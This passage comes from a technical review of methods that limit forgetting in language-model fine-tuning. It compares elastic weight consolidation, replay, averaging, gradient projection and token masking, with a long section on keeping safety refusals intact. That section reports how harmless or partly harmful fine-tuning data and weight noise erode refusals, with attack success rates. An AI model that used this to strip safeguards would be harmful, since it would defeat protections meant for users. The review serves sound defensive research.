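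The recovery came with lower scores on some other measures. With PPO, the dialogue model's score for avoiding toxic content was 8.87 after ordinary training and 8.48 after hybrid training, about the same as after instruction training alone. Its helpfulness score fell from 7.47 to 7.39. Wang and colleagues accept such losses because the method aims for a compromise between the two objectives rather than the maximum of either.

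### What the modified version saves

The main advantage of the modified importances is that they require less time and memory than the original EWC. On eight A800 GPUs, hybrid training of the 7B dialogue model with them took 1.26 times as long as ordinary DPO and needed 61 GB of memory instead of 53 GB. With the original EWC, it took 1.64 times as long and needed 74 GB.

The difference in time is larger than it needs to be, because Wang and colleagues describe estimating the Fisher information by computing a gradient for every training example. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi needed only a small sample, which would add very little time. The memory saving is more certain, because the original EWC stores an importance for every parameter. If the importances are as nearly equal as the formula implies, a developer could replace them with a single constant, which would take even less time and memory.

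## Protecting safety training from later fine-tuning

In hybrid alignment training, one developer runs every stage and holds all the data. After a chat model is released, however, customers may fine-tune it on data unrelated to safety. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that such fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. If the refusals weaken because the model forgets its safety training, EWC is an obvious remedy to try.

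### Refusals as an earlier objective

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, set out the case in these terms. Safety training is objective A, with its own dataset and a loss L_safe that is low when that training ends. The customer's data is objective B. A remedy should end at parameters θ where

L_safe(θ) ≈ L_safe(θ*)

with θ* the parameters at the end of safety training.

In this argument, safety is a separate, earlier task. Alssum and colleagues kept it separate in their experiments by training a base model for safety in its own stage before fine-tuning it. The boundary is less clear in a released chat model, which may have learned to refuse during several training stages that also covered other things.

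The argument also assumes that the new data does not contradict the old. This holds if a customer uploads mathematics problems. But if some of the uploaded examples answer harmful requests, the model learns to comply with such requests, which conflicts with A. Alssum and colleagues accept that the threat is then more than forgetting.

Fine-tuning on harmless data must still disturb weights that the refusals depend on. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found signs that refusals are unusually easy to disturb. They added random noise to a chat model's weights in increasing amounts. At a certain level the refusals disappeared, while the general quality of the responses was declining only slowly. One would expect this if L_safe is steep in some directions where the loss on ordinary tasks is fairly flat.

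It is less certain that the refusals are gone. Zheng and colleagues needed only ten examples to restore a chat model's lost refusals, which suggests they had been suppressed rather than erased. Suppression is as harmful as erasure, but it may call for a different remedy. In artificial-grammar experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues, a penalty on weight changes preserved what the model knew but did not keep the behaviour in use.

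### Elastic weight consolidation against replay

Alssum and colleagues tested EWC and five other methods on LLaMA2-7B. For the safety stage, they used 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on grade-school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing Python. They measured safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, averaged over three sets of requests. Another language model judged the responses.

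The best overall method was dark experience replay (DER), which stores some safety examples together with the logits z that the model gave for them before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning it adds this term to the loss:

λ × average of ‖ f(x) − z ‖²

where f(x) is the model's current logits for a stored example x. EWC keeps no examples, and neither does learning without forgetting (LwF), which in this version penalises changes in the model's final hidden layer on the customer's own data.

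The results with harmless data were as follows.

| Method | Mathematics: harmful answers (%) | Mathematics: score (%) | Sentiment: harmful answers (%) | Sentiment: score (%) | Python: harmful answers (%) | Python: score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
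| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

EWC made the model safer on all three tasks, but less so than DER on each. On mathematics, the model still learned the task, but EWC prevented only about a third of the harmful answers. On Python, EWC prevented most of them, but the coding score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. That fall is about three times its standard error, even though the test has only 164 problems. DER lowered the mathematics and Python scores by amounts small enough to be noise.

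The penalty seems to have been too weak for one task and too strong for another. A different λ for each task might have given a better compromise, but the paper does not report its λ. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi had to search over many orders of magnitude to find a λ that worked for BERT, so one result per task is weak evidence of how well EWC can perform with a well-chosen λ.

DER has the advantage of using safety examples throughout fine-tuning. That can't fully explain EWC's poor result, because LwF uses none and still did far better than EWC on mathematics and Python. Limiting changes in the model's internal activations worked better here than limiting changes in its weights.

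Alssum and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into the customer's data. They ran this harder test only on the methods with the best balance, which excluded EWC, so the study tested EWC only in three runs on one model with harmless data. The next table shows the attack success rate on the mathematics task as the share of harmful examples grows.

| Harmful share of the data | No protection (%) | LwF (%) | DER (%) |
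|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 55.6 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 59.9 | 4.8 |

The LwF figure at 10% harmful data may be a copying error, because the paper's main tables give LwF exactly the same attack success rates there as with no harmful data, across all three tasks. LwF's collapse at 20% is easier to explain. The method trains the model to keep its old activations on the customer's examples, while the harmful examples among them train it to change its answers.

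DER also did well on the other two models in the study, apparently with the same tenth of harmful data. It cut the attack success rate after mathematics training from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. The mathematics score fell by 1.6 points on Mistral and rose by 2.2 on Gemma. DER did not need many stored examples. On LLaMA2-7B, the attack success rate was 3.5% with 50 examples and 2.3% with 250.

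### Splitting an update by Fisher information

EWC ignores the links between parameters. AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, protects whole directions instead. For each layer that LoRA changes, it computes an empirical Fisher matrix F, off-diagonal entries included. It then finds the eigenvectors of F, which are directions ranked by how strongly the loss responds to movement along them. If the columns of U are the top few eigenvectors, P = UUᵀ picks out the part of any change that lies along them. The LoRA update BA splits into two parts:

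alignment-critical part = P(BA)
remaining part = (I − P)(BA)

The method adds a penalty on the alignment-critical part to the loss:

λ_A ‖ F^½ P(BA) ‖²

This is close to the EWC penalty, but it applies to directions instead of single parameters and uses the frozen weights as the anchor. Like the single-direction penalty of Wang, Gupta and colleagues, it would work on the example where the diagonal version failed, L_A = 5(θ₁ − θ₂)².

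Two further terms steady the remaining part and discourage overlap, or "collision", between the two parts.

Das and colleagues define the Fisher matrix F by the gradient of the loss on the new task, whereas EWC uses the old task. Large eigenvalues of their F therefore mark the directions that matter to the new task, which are not necessarily those that matter to refusals. To address this, they pushed the model along individual eigenvectors and found that refusals fell most along those with large eigenvalues. Perhaps this is because changes in some directions disturb nearly everything a model does. Gradients on refusals would be a more direct guide to which directions matter to refusals.

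The AlignGuard-LoRA paper tests its method on DriftCheck, its own set of 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmful. Training a Llama 3 model on summaries with plain LoRA lowered the share of harmful prompts it refused from 91.3% to 71.4%. When trained with AlignGuard-LoRA instead, the model refused 92.3%.

The Fisher penalty had a modest effect in the ablations. Removing it from the full method raised alignment drift, a score that combines lost refusals with added toxicity, by about 17%. The paper claims that the full method cuts drift by up to half. If the cut is half, the method without the Fisher penalty would still cut drift by about 41%. In another ablation, which added the parts one at a time, the penalty lowered the rate of needless refusals from 0.11 to 0.10 and a score for stereotyped answers from 0.40 to 0.38.

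Even these figures need caution, because the paper contradicts itself. It describes a refusal rate of 92.3% as a 50% reduction in the loss, but that rate is above the starting point, so all of the loss would have disappeared. One of the collision terms penalises any departure from a right angle between the two parts of the update. The method already splits the update into parts at right angles, so this term is always zero, but the paper reports that removing it raised drift by 11%.

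### Sensitive directions that change during training

Both EWC and a fixed split rely on measurements taken before fine-tuning begins. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that such measurements can give false reassurance. They start by assuming that the model matches its safety objectives exactly, which they call an idealisation and relax in an appendix. Their main result then needs three conditions:

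- A safety skill depends on a small number of steep directions, with almost no curvature elsewhere.
- The gradient of the new task is at first nearly at right angles to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss bends the path of training towards them.

After a short time t of plain gradient descent, the parameters have moved by about

−t g + ½ t² H_B g

where g is the new task's gradient at the start and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The −tg term barely touches the steep directions. The other term does, so movement along them grows with t². Harm grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴.

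A model with two parameters shows the effect. Suppose that training starts at (0, 0) with

L_safe = 50θ₁²
L_B = −θ₂ − 0.1θ₁θ₂

The first step changes only θ₂, which is harmless. But as θ₂ grows, L_B also begins to slope in θ₁, and θ₁ increases as about 0.05t². L_safe rises from 0.125 at t = 1 to sixteen times that, 2, at t = 2.

Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their proof describes training with no protection. In this example, adding the EWC penalty with λ = 1 holds θ₁ to about 0.002 and L_safe to about 0.0002 at t = 2. The penalty keeps acting as the training path bends, so bending alone does not make it fail. Removing the θ₁ component from every step would hold θ₁ at zero.

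A penalty can fail when the steep directions themselves turn. Springer and colleagues point out that the Fisher matrix changes as the parameters move, so a direction that was harmless at the start can become harmful. Change the example to

L_safe = 50(θ₁ − 0.1θ₂²)²

At (0, 0) the importances are 100 for θ₁ and zero for θ₂, so EWC lets θ₂ move freely. If the penalty holds θ₁ at zero, L_safe rises to 0.5 when θ₂ reaches 1 and to 8 when θ₂ reaches 2, while the EWC penalty stays at zero. The penalty even contributes to this rise, because L_safe would have stayed at zero if θ₁ had been free to increase to 0.1 as θ₂ reached 1 and to 0.4 as θ₂ reached 2.

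A natural remedy is to measure importance again during training. At (0, 1), the importance of θ₂ is 4 instead of zero, so a penalty based on a new estimate would start to resist the movement. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that protection might last if it tracked the changing directions. The appendix to AlignGuard-LoRA describes recomputing the protected directions every 1,000 steps, in runs of 5,000 to 8,000 steps, although another part of the paper describes computing them only once, at the start. Thorne and Vlachos also recomputed EWC's importances before each pass through their new data.

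A developer needs safety examples halfway through fine-tuning to re-estimate which weights refusals depend on, but EWC is attractive mainly because it can work without such examples. A developer who has them could replay them instead, and the replay method DER needed only 50 examples.

The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues checked for a few steep directions by estimating the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses, after compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some of that drop was inevitable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

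They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which measures how much of the change in weights lies along the steep directions. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the ratings for some of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
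|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The overlap score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones when all the weights were trained, but it showed no clear relation to harm with LoRA. The proposed explanation is that LoRA shifts the model's main directions, so the earlier measurements no longer apply. This could also be a problem for AlignGuard-LoRA, which relies on the same kind of measurement.

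Llama's LoRA results also suggest that fine-tuning does not inevitably weaken safety training. Training on the summaries or the mathematics problems did not make Llama more harmful, although the same mathematics problems seriously damaged Qwen's safety. Springer and colleagues did not measure how strongly the new task's curvature pulls towards the steep directions, because doing so takes too much compute. The harmfulness ratings cover models only after fine-tuning, so the t⁴ law remains a prediction about early training.

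### Gentler training settings

Kim and colleagues think that much of the damage can be avoided without special protection. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches they combined before each update. The original settings gave an attack success rate of 16.0%, while the best settings gave 4.6% without lowering the score for following instructions. At a high learning rate, extra passes through the data made little difference, because the weights had changed too much early in training. At a lower learning rate, the attack success rate dropped to 8.6%. Joshi and colleagues found the same sensitivity to learning rate in tests of other abilities.

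Better settings solved less of the problem in other models. These are attack success rates on the same set of harmful requests after training on Dolly:

| Model | Original settings (%) | Best settings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 13.3 |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0 | 18.3 |

On prompts that disguise a harmful request, the tuned Llama model still gave harmful answers 48.9% of the time, down from 57.5%. The paper gives no figure for the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not have caused all of these harmful answers. The tuned model's score on harmless prompts of the same style fell from 80.5% to 74.8%.

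The choice of data matters too. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the attack success rate at zero. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA resembled a safety dataset more closely than the other datasets did, but the resemblance was so slight that they doubt it explains the result.

Kim and colleagues still compare the problem to forgetting, but they dispute how severe it is and whether it needs a special remedy. *Unforgotten Safety*, a later paper that shares four authors with theirs, reports much larger losses. Its experiments used batches of only five examples and a base model given a short stage of safety training, which may both have made the refusals easier to lose. EWC's reduction from 66.0% to 44.8% might look different when compared with a well-tuned run without a penalty.

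In their experiments, uniform L2 regularisation lowered the attack success rate on Dolly only from 16.0% to 14.4%, and did not lower it on Alpaca, another instruction dataset. It also lowered the instruction-following score on both datasets. EWC might do better because it is selective, but they did not test it.

They recommend keeping a running average of the weights:

average_new = η × average_old + (1 − η) × current weights

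This brought the rate on Dolly down to 2.7%, which the paper attributes to the influence of the original weights. The printed formula does not support that explanation. The paper gives η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another, and even at 0.25 the original weights make up about a millionth of the average after ten steps. Either the code differs from the formula or the benefit has another cause.

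### Which examples define safety

The choice of safety examples determines what EWC protects, as does the choice of text used to stand in for pretraining data. If 5% of the safety examples show the model refusing one kind of request, a parameter that matters only for those refusals gets a twentieth of the importance it would get if all of them did, so later training can change it much more easily.

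Refusals with the fewest training examples may need the most protection. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) counted how often the model's response to each safety example turned harmful during fine-tuning. Some examples failed repeatedly while others never did. Mostly the same examples failed across three tasks and with different shares of harmful data. The fragile examples were often of kinds that were rare in the safety data, and their loss rose more steeply when the model's weights changed. A developer could give rare kinds more weight when computing parameter importances, but would have to identify them first.

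Safety also includes answering harmless questions. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on mathematics data mixed with some harmful data. Afterwards, the model protected with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 3.0% with LwF and 1.3% with no protection. The earlier safety training had included 5,000 prompts of this kind, but the paper describes DER's stored examples as all being harmful prompts with refusals. EWC could have the same problem if a developer computed importances from refusals alone, because it would then protect the model's tendency to refuse but not its ability to judge when to refuse.

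### Who applies the penalty

EWC works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning adds the penalty to the loss. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can do this because it controls the training procedure, even though the customers choose the data. But it normally has its own safety data, so it can also use replay, which did much better in the only direct comparison.

The case for EWC is stronger when a company downloads an open model and wants to keep its refusals but has no access to the original safety data. The company would have to estimate each weight's importance from substitute examples. Someone who downloads the model to remove its refusals will leave the EWC penalty out.

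Protection against someone who has the model's weights has to be built into those weights before release. To do this, Chen and colleagues first fine-tune a trial copy of the model to find its fragile safety examples. They then repeat the safety training with more emphasis on whichever group of examples the model is handling worse, and train it to keep refusing after small harmful changes to its weights. Across four fine-tuning tasks, this reduced harmful answers and preserved performance on the new task. The method doesn't require the customer's cooperation, but it prepares the model only for small changes, and someone with the weights can make larger ones.

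## Other ways to limit forgetting, compared with elastic weight consolidation

EWC limits forgetting by keeping important weights near their old values. A developer can instead keep the model's outputs close to what they were, prevent training steps from moving the weights in directions that harm old abilities, or choose training data that changes the model less. Few researchers have tested these methods against EWC on a language model, so most comparisons are indirect.

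### How the Fisher information links weights to outputs

The most direct way to preserve old behaviour is to penalise changes in the model's output probabilities on old inputs. EWC approximates such a penalty, because the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½ δᵀFδ for a small weight change δ, where F is the Fisher information. This formula comes from expanding the divergence in powers of δ. The divergence is the average of log p(y) − log p_δ(y) over outputs y drawn from the old model, where p and p_δ are the probabilities before and after the change. The first-order term is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The second-order term is ½ δᵀFδ because the average second derivative of log p(y) is −F.

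Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.8, and increasing a parameter increases that answer's logit by the same amount. F is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the parameter rises by 0.1, the true divergence is 0.00078 and the formula gives 0.0008. For a change of 3 in either direction, the formula gives 0.72, but the true divergence is 0.39 when the parameter rises and 0.97 when it falls.

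A penalty on changes in the model's outputs stays accurate even when the weights change a lot, but it requires old inputs at every training step. DER, which preserved refusals much better than EWC did, uses such a penalty.

Preference training measures its KL term on the new prompts, which can be a poor guide to behaviour on the old ones. In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and evolution strategies to teach Qwen2.5 3B to solve Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a calculation that reaches a target number. GRPO, a relative of PPO, scores each response against others to the same prompt, and they ran it with a KL penalty. Evolution strategies tries random changes to the weights and needs no gradients.

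GRPO and evolution strategies reached similar accuracy. GRPO changed the model's outputs far more on Countdown, the new task, while evolution strategies changed them more on older tasks, especially two common-sense tests. When the new task was logic puzzles, GRPO caused considerable forgetting despite its KL penalty, mostly in grade-school mathematics.

### A uniform pull towards the old weights

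Uniform anchoring is EWC with every importance set to the same value, so it needs no old data to estimate them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*, explain why it can still help. δᵀFδ is at most the largest eigenvalue of F times the squared length of δ, so a shorter update lowers the upper bound on the damage, whichever directions matter. If the curvatures are 10 and 0.1, a move of length 1 adds between 0.05 and 5 to the old loss. In their tests on image classifiers, the penalty reduced interference mainly by shrinking the updates, and too strong a penalty impaired new learning.

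Evolution strategies has a particular need for such a penalty. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the method moved the weights 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, while an older skill deteriorated. At each iteration the method makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise ε_n to each, and scores them on the new task. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

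θ_new = θ + α × average of (r_n ε_n)

where α is the step size and r_n is the copy's score relative to the others. Much of the noise has no bearing on the score, but some of it survives the averaging and accumulates. After T iterations, this random drift has carried a model with d weights a squared distance of about α²Td/N. With the settings of Schweighofer and colleagues (α = 0.0005, T = 500, N = 30), each weight drifts by about 0.002.

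Their remedy, anchored weight decay, follows each iteration with a small step back towards the original weights θ₀:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

At λ = 10, this removes 0.5% of the accumulated change each time. If the change were pure random drift, the final distance would fall to about 44% of its unprotected value (a calculation that is not in the paper). Raising N from 30 to 128 should instead reduce it to √(30/128), or 48%. The measured distances fit these estimates well, since 128 copies roughly halved the distance and anchoring with 30 copies gave a similar result.

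| Training on Countdown | Change on Countdown (points) | Average change on six older tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 30 copies, anchored | +43.8 | −1.0 |
| 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |

Anchoring added 1–2% to the running time, whereas 128 copies require more than four times as many evaluations. The evidence for less forgetting is weaker than it appears in the table. Each method had three runs and the unprotected ones varied widely, so the improvement of about four points is only about one and a half times its standard error. Some of the loss also reversed without protection. In one experiment, accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 8 points over the first 300 iterations but had recovered by the end.

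Schweighofer and colleagues do not include EWC in their main experiments. They weight all parameters equally because a language model has countless possible old tasks and no single dataset represents them. EWC beat a uniform penalty in both studies of fact-checking models, but in those studies the researchers could sample data from the old task.

### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

Another way to stay near the old weights is to stop occasionally during training and average the current weights with the old ones. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, call this sequential fine-tuning with averaging. At fixed intervals, and again at the end, they replace θ with

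βθ₀ + (1 − β)θ

where β is normally 0.5, and then carry on training. Anchored weight decay is the same operation with β = 0.005 after every step. Kleiman and colleagues show that averaging after every gradient step is equivalent to training with a uniform penalty, apart from a rescaled learning rate. If each weight had its own β, proportional to its importance, averaging would approximate EWC.

The paper compares averaging with EWC on one small network, trained to classify even digits and then odd ones. The uniform penalty gave a better compromise between the two tasks than EWC, and averaging with well-chosen settings beat both. The paper plots these results but gives no scores. They are slim evidence about language models, on which the paper compares averaging only with replay and other ways of merging weights.

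In those experiments, the models learned mathematics first and then law. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, and the law score is the average score on three tests.

| Training | Llama 2 7B: maths (%) | Llama 2 7B: law (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B: maths (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B: law (%) | Pythia 2.8B: maths (%) | Pythia 2.8B: law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 42 | 36 | 60 | 38 | 38 | 51 |
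| Then law, no protection | 0 | 81 | 0 | 88 | 0 | 77 |
| Then law, averaged once at the end | 0 | 70 | 1 | 87 | 5 | 70 |
| Then law, averaged every quarter | 46 | 54 | 35 | 87 | 31 | 68 |
| Then law, with 10% old data | 49 | 52 | 51 | 89 | 33 | 73 |

Averaging every quarter preserved most of the mathematical ability of Llama and Pythia and more than half of Qwen's, without using old data. Replay preserved more in all three models. With either method, Llama learned much less about law than it could have.

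The zero scores probably make the forgetting look worse than it is. The original Qwen2.5 1.5B also scored zero on this test, but Schweighofer and colleagues measured 58% on GSM8K for its instruction-trained version. Much of the score may therefore depend on the format of the answer.

Frequent averaging works partly by keeping the model closer to its old weights. Pythia ended 91 units from its mathematics checkpoint without averaging, 45.5 with one average at the end, and 24.2 with four. Training after an average also helps, because it lets the model adapt to the averaged weights. A single final average of three-quarters old weights and one-quarter new would put the model about 23 units away, but it scored 27% on mathematics and 59% on law, worse than four averages on both.

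Researchers have also used averaging in alignment training. In 2023, Yong Lin and colleagues compared remedies for the alignment tax and found that interpolating between the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off. Averaging once, at the end of training, helped there but failed in the law experiment, perhaps because RLHF usually changes a model less than instruction training on an unrelated subject does.

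### Removing harmful directions from each step

Unlike a weight penalty, gradient projection acts from the first step, by removing the part of the update that would change the loss on old tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use it to preserve general abilities during safety training. Their method, OGPSA, computes a gradient on a small set of examples for each ability worth preserving. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these reference gradients, the safety gradient g becomes

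g − U(Uᵀg)

In the earlier example, the gradients were (2, 0.1) for A and (−1, 3) for B. Removing the part of B's gradient that lies along A's leaves (−0.15, 3.04). To first order, a step using this new gradient doesn't change the loss on A, and it reduces the loss on B by 93% as much as the original step would.

EWC leaves out the slope of the old loss, while OGPSA leaves out its curvature. At an exact minimum of the old loss the slope is zero, so OGPSA would have no gradient to project out of the update. Projection also blocks steps that would have improved the old abilities, because it removes the part of the update that lies along the old gradient, whatever its sign.

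Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety examples and compared several ways of limiting the side effects. StrongREJECT tests resistance to harmful requests, SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Instruction training on safety data | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 72.0 |
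| Averaged with the original | 66.7 | 2.2 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| LoRA | 95.5 | 0.7 | 51.4 | 71.5 |
| Mixed with general data | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 69.9 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 |

OGPSA kept nearly all of the safety gain and lost little elsewhere. The paper's headline figure, the average relative change on ten tests, is less informative. It is 39.1% for OGPSA and 33.9% for unprotected training, but OGPSA leads only because of SimpleQA, where unprotected training's drop from 3.3% to 0.8% counts as a 76% loss. Without SimpleQA, the average would be about 46% for unprotected training and 42% for OGPSA.

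The method needs examples of the old abilities throughout training, though 50 to 200 per ability were enough. When Sun and colleagues computed the reference directions only once, before DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.5%, about the same as with no protection. Recomputing them every five steps raised the score to 3.4%. The fixed importances in EWC could become outdated in the same way, but the main comparisons do not include EWC.

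LoRA also restricts the directions in which the weights can change, because each correction has a low rank. But the restriction does not depend on which directions matter for the old abilities, and in this experiment LoRA harmed instruction following more than full fine-tuning did. The gap was wider after instruction training and then DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, where instruction following was 16.8% with LoRA and 43.3% without it. EWC-LoRA adds information about how important the weights are to the old abilities.

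### Replay with real and substitute data

Of the alternatives, replay has done best in comparisons with EWC, in the experiments on both invented biographies and refusals. It also reduced the alignment tax in InstructGPT, where OpenAI had the original training data.

For the general-data row in the table above, Sun and colleagues mixed in 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stands in for whatever data Qwen was trained on. The added examples diluted the safety training and lowered the instruction-following score further. Training on the mixture also used more than six times as many tokens and took 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for safety training alone and 2 hours 56 minutes for OGPSA.

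A poor stand-in would weaken EWC as well, but it would not compete with the new examples for training steps.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

Reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities better than instruction training, even with no added protection against forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how far each method moves the model's output distribution on the new task. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that forgetting correlates strongly with the KL divergence from the original model, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses favours solutions with a small divergence.

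For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, with the other 0.5 going to wrong answers. Instruction training on the less likely answer pushes its probability towards 1, where the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. Reinforcement learning can reward both correct answers. If it doubles their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, which is the smallest possible for a model that is always right.

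The Countdown experiment shows that this rule does not always hold. Evolution strategies had the lower divergence on the new task but caused more forgetting, because the weights drifted in directions that the new task did not constrain. The rule may hold among methods that follow gradients and fail when random drift is large. EWC avoids this problem by estimating the divergence on old inputs, though only crudely.

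### Training on words the model already expects

Developers can get some of the same advantage in instruction training by changing the examples. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses the original model to compute the probability of each token in the training answers, then excludes from the loss any token with a probability below 0.4 (a perplexity above 2.5). This removes about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens, the ones with the largest gradients.

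The researchers compared this masking with two ways of rewriting the data. In one, the model writes its own answers and the researchers keep the correct ones. In the other, an earlier form of self-distillation, the model rephrases the reference answers. The table shows relative changes in score for Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained with LoRA in every case.

| Training data | Python: new task (%) | Python: other tasks (%) | Maths: new task (%) | Maths: other tasks (%) | Preparation for Python |
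|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −2.2 | −34.7 | −17.8 | −14.1 | None |
| Model's own correct answers | +1.6 | +3.1 | +9.6 | +0.3 | 16.8 GPU hours |
| Rephrased answers | −9.6 | −5.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 | 37 minutes |
| Reference answers, unlikely tokens masked | +3.2 | −0.2 | +6.4 | −0.3 | 4.5 minutes |

Masking almost eliminated the forgetting with very little downside. However, ordinary training made the model worse even at the task it was learning, so the baseline is weak, and gentler training settings might have avoided some of the damage. The main comparison does not include EWC.

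Masking should also work badly when the aim is to teach new facts. A date or name the model does not know has a low probability, so masking would remove it from the loss. The method suits skills the model already partly has, such as writing Python. EWC has no such restriction in principle, although a strong penalty can also block new learning.

A more recent method, self-distillation fine-tuning, keeps the new information. In the 2026 version by Shenfeld and colleagues, one copy of the model is given a worked demonstration and acts as the teacher. The copy being trained responds without the demonstration and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of its response. This requires no old data, but generating responses makes training slower.

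### Adding weights during sleep

Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post of October 2026, introduces a method that expands the model so that new knowledge does not have to overwrite old knowledge. The underlying paper, by Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, divides the model's layers into blocks that change at different rates. Before a fast-changing block takes on an update, the model goes through a consolidation phase:

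1. Compute the update but do not apply it yet.
2. Add a small low-rank module to the next, slower-changing block, and freeze all the other weights.
3. Train the new module so that the model with the update reproduces the outputs of the model without it. The training text comes from the models themselves.
4. Apply the update and clear any temporary modules from the fast block.

Step 3 is an output penalty that needs no stored data. A second phase, "dreaming", trains the model to write practice material. This phase fine-tunes separate copies of the model on selected samples and rewards the samples that improve a copy's performance.

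Behrouz and colleagues compared the consolidation phase with EWC on three text-classification datasets, adding classes over time. The consolidation phase was more accurate on all three, but the paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. EWC performs worst in this setting, called class-incremental learning, so the result may be weak evidence about a model whose prompts name the task.

Another test measured how well a model answered questions about 200 passages after training on them. The full method scored 46.2%, compared with 36.2% without dreaming and 32.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. These scores are evidence of better learning but not of less forgetting, because the test did not cover older abilities. The consolidation phase did limit forgetting when models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other. With three stages of consolidation, the model scored nearly as well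 as when it learned each language separately.

### What elastic weight consolidation still offers

The methods differ most in what they require while the model is learning the new task.

| Method | Old or substitute data during later training | Main extra cost | Direct comparison with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | None | Anchor and importances | – |
| Uniform anchoring | None | Anchor | Worse on BERT, better on one small digit network |
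| Checkpoint averaging | None | One saved checkpoint | Better on the same digit network |
| OGPSA | 50–200 examples per ability | About 60% more training time | Not in the main tests |
| Replay | Yes | Storage and extra training examples | Better on biographies and refusals |
| Masking unlikely tokens | None | One pass over the new data | Not in the main tests |
| Sleep framework | None, the model generates text | New weights and text generation | Better on three classification datasets |

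EWC needs no old data during later training, an advantage over replay when a data licence expires or privacy rules forbid storing the data. Unlike the sleep framework, it also leaves the model's size and speed unchanged.

Uniform anchoring and checkpoint averaging have the same advantages as EWC and need less computation, so EWC is worth using only if its importance estimates improve the results. They are most likely to do so when a developer knows which abilities matter and can collect examples of them before training. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest adding EWC's importance estimates to anchored weight decay in that case.
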